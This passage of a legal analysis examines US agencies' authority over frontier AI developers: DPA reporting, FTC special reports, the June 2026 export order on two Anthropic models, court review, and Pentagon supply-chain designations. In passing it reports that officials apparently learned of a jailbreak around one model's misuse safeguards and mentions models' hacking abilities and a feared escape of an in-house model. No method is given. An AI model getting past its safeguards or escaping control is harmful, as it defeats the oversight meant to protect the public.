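The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not repeal section 705 or the 2012 delegation to the Commerce Department. BIS still surveys industry. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on barriers to 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America. BIS could therefore propose an AI reporting requirement again without a new statute, but it would need a new explanation because the 2024 notice relied on Biden's order for its definitions and much of its content.

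The bigger practical weakness is that most of the Act is temporary. Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025, then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August 2 draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. The spending act that followed became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The administration was still using the Act in October, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. As of December 5, 2026, the Act's temporary powers therefore appear to be in force for six more days unless Congress extends them again.

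The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few permanent sections of the Act, but the power to collect information is not among them. If the rule proposed in 2024 had been in effect in 2025, a quarterly notice would have been due on October 15, during the lapse, and BIS would have had trouble enforcing it.

Congress may also change the Act's wording. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists the parts the bill would amend, including the definition of national defense and the section on collecting information. A future reporting rule might therefore rest on different wording than BIS relied on in 2024.

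### The FTC's special reports

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act gives the FTC permanent power to order companies to file annual or special reports, or to answer specific questions, about their organization, conduct, practices and management. The FTC doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency may investigate simply because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law, as long as its demands are reasonably relevant and not too vague.

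The FTC has already used this power on AI developers. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to explain their investments and partnerships. Recurring reports also have a precedent. In the 1970s the FTC required hundreds of large manufacturers to file annual financial reports, and an appeals court upheld the program in 1978.

For in-house AI, section 6(b) has some advantages over the Defense Production Act. Its terms "conduct" and "practices" easily cover how a company uses an unreleased model, and the FTC wouldn't have to connect its questions to military supply. The agency also wouldn't have to prove consumer injury, which it must do before banning a practice as unfair. It could avoid the White House paperwork review by sending identical questions to nine companies or fewer, enough to reach the leading American developers.

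The FTC is less suited to asking about security. BIS works with the military and has an obvious reason to ask how a developer protects its weights from foreign spies. The FTC could ask too, but a developer that refused to answer would have a better argument that the question wasn't relevant to the agency's work.

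## Export-control law and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Section 705 and the FTC's special reports let the government ask questions. Export-control law also lets it forbid a transaction until a company obtains a license. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used that power to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the people affected were customers, but the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, which raised the question of how far export law applies inside a developer's offices.

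The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes it as broad authority over exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, the 2018 Act has no expiration date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations.

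### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central requirement, that Anthropic apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The Act's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens, permanent residents and a few others, such as refugees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

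Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because BIS informs one company that it needs a license without first publishing a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas Lutnick's covered all foreigners worldwide.

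Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. It added that other public models could find the same software flaws.

The dispute was over by the end of the month:

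- **June 18.** Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the order's legal and factual basis in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published.
- **June 23.** Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.
- **June 26.** Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.
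- **June 30.** Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releases.

BIS has not given up the power it claimed. The last letter reserved the right to impose the requirement again, and *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so. In July, the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported.

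### The provision on emerging technology

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Act as numbered in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), directs the Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It permits interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expected BIS to send some letters to individual companies before it had a general rule.

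However, the provision covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several agencies must identify the technology together. They must consider how it is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. They must also allow a period for public comment.

Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require it. That may be true of such letters in general, but section 4817 allows this power to be used only for technologies identified through an interagency process.

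The government could reply that interim controls exist for emergencies and would be useless if BIS had to wait for public comments. The text instead allows for urgency by letting BIS impose an interim control after it identifies a technology and before it finishes a permanent rule. The government might also argue that identification had already begun in November 2018, when BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But BIS was asking how to define and identify such technologies, and its notice did not identify any kind of frontier model as needing controls.

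Section 4817(b)(4) also forbids the Secretary to control technology that falls under the exemptions in the emergency powers statute, IEEPA, which bars the President from controlling "informational materials" such as publications and films. Section 4813(b) applies a similar limit to the rest of the export powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mistakenly treats the bar on controlling informational materials as missing from export-control law.

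Legion argues in its complaint that Fable 5 is informational material. It also claims that the order exceeds both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The informational-material argument is stronger for a model's written answers than for the model itself, which is also a tool that can find and exploit software flaws. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials excludes some items under security controls, so a court would have to decide several new questions before Legion could win on this ground.

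### The military-intelligence regulation

Lutnick's second source of authority was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025). It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The item does not have to be on the government's list of controlled goods and technology. This mattered in June because BIS was not enforcing any entry on the list that covered AI models.

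The regulation covers foreign military intelligence, which is only part of the danger from a powerful hacking model. BIS can act if an item might go to a listed country's military intelligence organization, such as Russia's GRU, or might be used to develop, produce, operate or maintain certain military items in support of one. The regulation would cover a GRU officer who used Fable 5 to break into a hospital's computers, even if the hacking involved no military item. It would not cover an ordinary criminal in Moscow who did the same, unless BIS found an unacceptable risk that the model would pass to military intelligence.

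The order's geographic scope is a bigger problem, because the regulation names particular countries, while the order applied equally to a Russian officer, a Canadian paralegal and a British engineer at Anthropic. The government's best answer is that foreign spies hide their nationality and location. If Chinese military intelligence could open an account through a company in Canada, requiring a license only for users in China would achieve little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear some factual basis but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The words "specific exports" also don't easily cover every export to everyone.

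*Loper Bright* concerned statutes, so courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). The regulation must be genuinely ambiguous, and the reading must reflect the agency's considered judgment. Courts usually don't defer to a new reading that takes companies by surprise, so they probably wouldn't defer to Lutnick's. Even if they did, a regulation cannot give BIS more power than the statute does.

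### What counts as an export

Both provisions apply only if there is an export or a similar transfer. The Act's definition of "export" includes two things:

1. sending an item out of the United States "in any manner"
2. releasing or transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's country

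Lutnick's letter also mentioned "transfer (in-country)", which the Act defines as a change of use or user within the same foreign country. The term therefore doesn't cover sharing a model within the United States, such as between colleagues in San Francisco.

"Technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified the items for which the models were supposed to be necessary. A model's weights fit the definition best, since nobody can run the model without them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated weights as technology in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put those of some advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and stopped enforcing it. Part of the rule's text was still in the published regulations on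 August 17, 2026, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

Under those regulations, technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when a foreign person receives it in speech or writing. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release.

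BIS had also issued three advisory opinions on remote computing:

- In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power over the internet. It concluded that they send the customer no goods, software or technology, so the service falls outside the export regulations and the provider need not ask about nationality.
- In 2011 BIS advised that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licenses for foreign administrators who might see customers' data while maintaining its systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) discusses the first two opinions.
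- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covered foreign customers who use software on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, but added that there "may be export of technology".

Critics of the order rely heavily on these opinions, though none fits Anthropic's situation exactly. The customers in the 2009 opinion ran their own programs on someone else's computers, whereas Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answers. The 2014 opinion is closer because the customers used the vendor's software. Its reservation about technology helps the government, since a model's answer might itself contain controlled information. The 2011 opinion concerned customers' data and gives little guidance on employees who handle their own company's weights.

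In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled technology (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Mayer Brown treats the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needs more authority, but that puts too much weight on one chamber's vote, eight years after Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act. The sponsors may have wanted only to remove doubt about BIS's existing authority. BIS's opinions are better evidence that the current Act does not cover remote access.

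### Prompts, staff use and model weights

The June order treated three quite different acts alike:

| What the foreign person does | What that person receives | Authority to require a license |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts as a customer | Answers from a model on an American server | Weak, unless an answer contains controlled technology |
| Uses the model as the developer's employee | Answers, and perhaps internal code or technical documents | Depends on what the employee sees |
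| Handles the weights | A copy of the model, or the ability to make one | Strong |

**Customers.** A customer abroad sends a question and gets back text, while the model stays on its server. The government could argue that this access amounts to a release because of distillation, in which a rival collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. The Harvard essay gives a good reply by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering software. The regulations on deemed exports cover source code, which programmers write and read, but exclude object code, the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backward from object code to something like the source code, but that possibility does not make every transfer of object code a release. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model a release.

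The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs could be "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking software. If Fable 5 sent a user in Moscow the controlled design of such a tool, that information would have left the country, and it should make no difference that a model wrote it. This theory would justify requiring a license for particular kinds of answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers, which was the factual dispute between the government and Anthropic.

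**Staff who use the model.** A Canadian engineer at Anthropic who asks the model to tidy a spreadsheet is in much the same position as a customer. But if the engineer asks it to rewrite the training code for the next model and reads the result, the engineer has seen source code, and perhaps technical information about how to build a frontier model. If BIS had properly controlled that information, showing it to the engineer would be a deemed export. In-house AI research is therefore more exposed to export law than ordinary office use, because of what the employee learns rather than the use of the model itself.

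Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a control like the June order could also apply to foreign employees of Anthropic's customers, including when company software automatically sends their requests to the model. Under the ordinary reading of "release", those employees should be treated like any other customer.

If an engineer in California sends a copy of the weights to the London office, an item has left the United States, so the meaning of "release" doesn't matter. If the engineer instead gives the copy to a British colleague in the same California office, the government has to show that the weights are technology or source code. Rozenshtein calls the weights the actual technology item, and the Harvard essay likewise says that access to them is probably a release.

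Anthropic could object that weights resemble object code, since they are billions of numbers that a computer runs and no person can read. BIS could answer that it classified weights as technology in 2025, and that someone who has them needs little else to run the model. The government has the stronger argument, but no court has settled the question. A foreign administrator who had permission to open the weights but never did so would have only potential access, which would not be enough by itself.

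The Harvard essay mentions another defense, an exception for published software. That exception would offer little protection for Fable 5's weights, since Anthropic never published them.

### The best case for the order

A defender of the order would first point to the Act's breadth. Congress wrote that "export" *includes* the two actions in its definition, which suggests that other actions may count too. It told the President to control exports regardless of the form of the transaction, so a subscription should not be exempt merely because it isn't a sale. One of the Act's stated purposes is to keep items from being used in activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure, which fairly describes the danger from a powerful hacking model. The Act also directs the President to prevent unauthorized transfers of American technology to foreigners inside the United States.

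The government could also argue that Congress ratified BIS's practice. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains that the Act codified long-standing BIS policies. This argument strongly supports deemed exports, which Congress wrote into the definition. But it works against the government on remote access, because by 2018 BIS had been telling companies in advisory opinions for nine years that remote computing was generally not an export. Members of Congress may never have heard of those opinions, so neither side can rely on them too heavily.

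Critics can cite other parts of the same Act, which require officials to fully consider the effect on the economy, use controls only as far as necessary and tailor them to technologies that pose a serious threat. The order looks poorly tailored because it locked out Anthropic's own foreign security engineers along with its customers. If other public models could do the same things, as Anthropic said, the order also achieved little. Judges would probably be cautious about that last criticism, because it depends on a judgment about foreign threats that the government is better placed to make.

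### How a court would probably rule

A court would have difficulty reaching these questions because the Act exempts most export decisions from review under the APA. If a court did reach them and applied *Loper Bright*, it would not defer to the government on the meaning of "export", because the Act does not expressly let BIS define the word. The Act's two examples both involve a foreign person getting the item itself or technical information about it, and a customer who receives an answer from Fable 5 usually gets neither. BIS's view would also carry little weight under *Skidmore* because it contradicts what the agency had told companies since 2009. The order was therefore probably unlawful as it applied to ordinary customers.

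The Act gives BIS power over the weights, but Lutnick had to exercise it through a valid provision, and the two he cited fit the order poorly. Section 4813(a)(15) is more general and provides for notifying individual companies that they need an export license. The four House members asked whether the department was relying on it. If it was not, the government's lawyers could not easily invoke it later, because courts normally judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

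BIS could avoid much of this trouble by issuing a public rule that puts model weights back on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests listing them in a temporary category that BIS keeps for items it has not finished classifying.

The major questions doctrine would probably not change the result for customers. The order named only one company, but if remote use is an export, BIS could require a license before a foreigner used almost any American software online. Justice Gorsuch would want clear and specific authority for such a broad power, and the Act contains none. Justices Barrett and Kagan would reach the same result by reading "export" in its ordinary sense. Justice Kavanaugh would not apply the doctrine to national security, but he would still require the statute's text to cover the action. He relied on past practice in voting to uphold the tariffs, and here past practice favors Anthropic.

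On the weights, the government could satisfy even Gorsuch, because the Act specifically mentions releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States.

The doctrine would matter to a judge who thought the text slightly favored the government on remote access. On that reading, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would probably uphold the order and Gorsuch would not. Roberts has left open how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs outside tariffs, so his vote is hard to predict.

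### Research by US citizens

Export law gives BIS very little control over research that Americans do by themselves. Under BIS's regulations, sending technology or software from one person in the United States to another is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 30 of whom are foreign persons. BIS could require licenses before those 30 handled the weights, but the other 70 could continue training the model, use it every day and let it run AI experiments without exporting anything.

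The Act does contain one power that does not depend on an export: the President must control US persons' activities related to specific nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and a few other subjects. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added rules on support for foreign military intelligence services in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). As an example of how this power works, BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion that a cloud provider outside the export rules still needed a license if it *knew* that its service would directly assist certain missile projects or the making of chemical or biological weapons.

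AI research is not on that list. Testing whether a model could design a dangerous pathogen would come closer than most AI research, but the Act refers to "specific" weapons, and testing a model for a dangerous ability is not the same as helping someone build a weapon. The list also suggests that Congress named the subjects when it wanted to regulate Americans' activities that don't involve exports.

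BIS has some indirect influence over the rest of the laboratory. It can attach conditions to a license, demand information it needs to administer the Act and require measures to ensure compliance. A developer that depends on its 30 foreign researchers might accept an outside security audit that also affects their American colleagues. A limit on automated research by the whole staff would be much harder to justify as a license condition, because it would have little to do with what foreigners receive.

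Export law could therefore support a narrow version of the reporting rule, covering foreign employees and their access to weights. It could also support the part of the safeguard rule that keeps unlicensed foreigners away from the weights. But it gives BIS no basis to require a license before American employees use a new model, or to limit the research they do with it.

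## Whether and how a developer can get an agency's action reviewed

The June order on Anthropic's models was probably unlawful as it applied to ordinary customers, but no court ruled on it. A weak legal basis constrains an agency only if someone sues and a judge has the power to decide the case. Congress has barred the usual lawsuits challenging export controls, and officials can also pressure a developer without taking any action that a court would review.

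### Who can sue, and when

A plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A developer that has to obey a rule nearly always has standing, and a customer that loses access to a model can have it too. The developer usually doesn't have to break the rule before suing. Since *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), companies have been able to sue early when they must otherwise choose between expensive compliance and the risk of penalties.

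People who want stricter rules have a much harder time getting a court to review an agency's action. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors lacked standing to challenge looser rules on an abortion drug they did not prescribe. Someone who fears that an in-house model will escape, but has not been harmed by any model, would probably lack standing for the same reason. Courts will therefore hear far more challenges to AI rules for being too strict than for being too weak.

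The APA generally allows review only of final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and legal consequences must follow from the decision. In February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic sued. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that eight civilian agencies had taken final action by ordering an end to their use of the company's products. Five others, including the Commerce Department, had only taken steps toward complying with the president's directive, so Anthropic's APA claim against them failed.

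An informal announcement can be final agency action. The same court reviewed a social media post in which Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this and argued he could not have meant it. Judge Rita Lin held that the test for finality is practical and that Hegseth had told companies, in unqualified terms, to stop dealing with Anthropic if they wanted to work for the military.

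Most suits against the federal government must begin within six years. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this period starts when a rule injures the plaintiff, even if the agency issued the rule long before. A truck stop that opened in 2018 could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. If an agency issued the reporting rule in 2027, a developer that first had to comply in 2034 could sue as late as 2040. Some statutes allow much less time. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes a 60-day limit for challenges under one procurement law.

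### What a court can order

A court that finds a rule unlawful under the APA usually vacates it, which cancels the rule for everyone. An injunction orders particular officials to take an action or to stop taking one. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), six justices held that federal courts probably have no power to issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. An injunction may go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

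If one developer got the reporting rule vacated, nobody would have to file reports, but if it won only an injunction, its competitors would still have to file until they sued as well. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court left open whether the APA authorizes vacatur. Justice Gorsuch has argued that it does not, and Justice Kavanaugh that it does. Lower courts continue to vacate rules.

A judge can also send a decision back to the agency without canceling it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, did this in 2026 in the case of Hesai, a Chinese company on a Pentagon list of military-linked firms. Hesai won on procedural grounds but stayed on the list. When the government asked for the same remedy in California, Judge Lin refused because the errors there were substantive and the government had shown no harm from more than five months under a preliminary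 injunction.

### Statutes that close the ordinary route

The Export Control Reform Act exempts officials' actions under it from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. So BIS can issue an export rule without notice and comment, and a developer cannot use the APA to have the rule set aside as arbitrary or beyond the statute. A civil penalty requires a formal hearing, where the developer could argue that it never needed a license. But the developer would first have to go ahead without a license and risk criminal penalties.

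The Defense Production Act has a narrower exemption, which frees regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but leaves judicial review in place. The Act separately requires agencies to publish regulations for at least 30 days of comment, though officials can postpone the comment period in urgent circumstances. If BIS had finalized its 2024 reporting rule, a developer could have sought ordinary judicial review.

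Exemptions from review can also cover less than they appear to. Section 3252 of title 10, a Pentagon procurement statute, bars court review when officials limit disclosure of a decision to exclude a supplier. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the bar might cover only the decision to keep information secret, not the exclusion itself.

### Constitutional and ultra vires claims

A developer without an APA claim can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court said that Congress must be especially clear if it wants to bar such claims. The export statute mentions only the APA, so a developer could argue that an export order restricted its speech or denied it fair notice.

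A developer cannot turn every statutory argument into a constitutional one, however. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Lin relied on that case when she rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products. That was the only one of Anthropic's claims that failed completely.

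A developer's other option is an ultra vires claim, which alleges that an official acted wholly outside the power a statute grants. *NRC v. Texas* (2025) left little room for such claims. Texas and a landowner had challenged a federal license to store nuclear waste, but they could not seek court review in the ordinary way because they had not properly joined the licensing proceeding. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for six justices that an ultra vires claim requires action "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute and is unavailable where Congress has provided another adequate way to obtain review.

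If BIS issued another order like the one in June and a customer sued, the customer's best argument would be that reading an answer from an American server is not an export. But no provision specifically forbids BIS from controlling remote access, so a judge could agree with the customer's reading and still reject the claim. Legion's argument about informational materials is weaker on the merits but fits the test better, because the Act expressly forbids the Secretary from controlling such materials.

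The government might add that Congress wanted no review of export decisions. The customer could reply that the Act removes one kind of lawsuit but neither provides another nor expressly forbids the rest. Even if the customer won, it could get only an injunction, because vacatur comes from the APA. After *CASA*, that injunction would protect only the customer who sued, unless it had sued on behalf of a class.

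### How the Legion suit ended

Legion LegalTech dropped its suit after Lutnick lifted the June controls and the company regained access to the models. No judge decided what counts as an export or whether a model is informational material.

If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that the case was moot, meaning that there was no longer a dispute to decide. Legion would have had a good answer in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). In that case, the government removed a man from the No Fly List during his lawsuit and promised not to put him back on it based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not end the case, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't do the same thing again. In his final letter, Lutnick expressly kept the option of restoring the controls. But a customer whose service works again has little reason to keep paying lawyers just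 to get a ruling.

Judges can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2026, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a ruling at that speed would have come after they ended if the plaintiff had waited more than a day to sue.

### Two courts and two Pentagon designations

The March suit grew out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

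| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | District court in California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
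| Result | Unlawful; designation vacated | Upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had also dropped its early claim that the company could shut Claude off during a military operation. Lin found that Hegseth never seriously considered milder measures, though the statute requires him to, and that the risk assessment came from the wrong official. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before acting.

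The D.C. Circuit majority read the broader wording of section 4713, part of a 2018 law, to cover open conduct. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. The court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

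Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", must mean something deceptive and subversive. She warned that the next AI supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, largely agrees with her. The majority's best evidence is that Congress wrote "any person" in one statute and "adversary" in the other. Henderson's best argument is that the majority's reading lets a supplier become a security risk merely by enforcing its contract. The majority and Henderson both used ordinary tools of interpretation, as *Loper Bright* requires, and neither deferred to the Pentagon's reading of the law, though the majority did give extra weight to the Pentagon's assessment of the danger.

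The two statutory holdings are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The constitutional conclusions are much harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation for protected speech and no urgency that excused the lack of a hearing. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that urgency justified hearing the company afterward. It also treated any failure to give the required statutory notice as harmless, because Anthropic had since asked the Pentagon to reconsider and been refused.

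Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive branch, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. In California, Lin's judgment replaced her preliminary injunction, which the government had appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). Until a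 higher court intervenes, the section 4713 designation remains in force and the section 3252 designation does not.

Both statutes concern what the government buys, and neither would let the Pentagon stop a developer from training a model or using it in-house. The designations could still put a developer under great pressure. Anthropic estimated that restoring the measures blocked in California would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

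### A voluntary framework, or a license?

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, calls for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, which makes legal sense because no statute clearly authorizes a licensing system for AI models. By asking for cooperation, the administration avoids having to name such a statute.

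*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after the order, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that saw both events might reasonably conclude that it needed approval, whatever the order said. It also could not easily find out what approval required. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding the framework's details.

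The administration defends the framework as voluntary, and a company that declines to take part breaks no law. Early access also lets officials warn a developer while it can still fix a problem. Defenders can fairly reply to Conner that Lutnick could not have been punishing Anthropic in June for refusing to join the framework, because the administration reportedly finished it only in August. The disagreement is about what happens to a company that declines, and there is no public example yet.

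The framework's 30-day period runs up to a model's release, so the framework does not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

A developer would have trouble challenging the framework in court. The President is not an agency under the APA, so the developer could not use that statute to challenge the order itself. An agency's request for early access has no legal consequences if the developer may refuse, so it is probably not final action. A threat could change that. According to the California court, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days at a February meeting to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. A judge would have much more to review in an ultimatum like that than in a request, particularly once the official carries out the threat.

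A developer can also challenge agency pressure under the First Amendment, but only some kinds of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA proceed with a suit against a New York regulator accused of pressuring insurers to drop the group because of its advocacy. The Court explained that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them in order to suppress speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals.

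A developer that received a direct threat over its public criticism would have a strong case under *Vullo*. If officials instead asked a developer to postpone a release, it would have to show that the request was really a threat and that releasing a model is protected speech, which is uncertain. Like the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, the developer's customers would have trouble showing that the government caused the delay, since the developer might have delayed the model anyway.

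### Explaining a rule for models the agency has never seen

When the APA does apply, the agency must also give good reasons. A court sets aside a decision as arbitrary and capricious if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because they doubted the automatic belts would work. The Supreme Court rejected the decision because the regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone.

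Regulators of in-house AI would often lack the most important evidence. The developer has the model, the test results and the records of how staff use it, and the agency may have seen none of them. The Pentagon had used Claude for well over a year, yet Judge Lin called its record slim. The record was mainly a four-page memorandum written one business day after Hegseth announced his decision. The day after the designation became final, an official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, which Lin took as further evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the parallel designation, so judges can disagree sharply about how much evidence is enough.

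Courts do not require an agency to be certain of the facts before it acts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court upheld a change to media ownership rules although the agency had little data on one disputed effect. The agency had asked the public for better data and received none, and the Court held that the APA did not require it to commission its own study. An AI regulator should therefore ask developers for evidence when it proposes a rule. A developer that withheld its test results would struggle to argue later that the agency had failed to consider them. But a judge might question why the agency did not demand those results if it had the power to do so.

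The Commerce Department's confidential, voluntary tests of some models could supply the missing evidence. But since *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit has required agencies to disclose the technical data behind a proposed rule so that the public can comment on it. The department would have to publish at least a useful summary, which developers might resist if the tests revealed trade secrets or ways to misuse a model.

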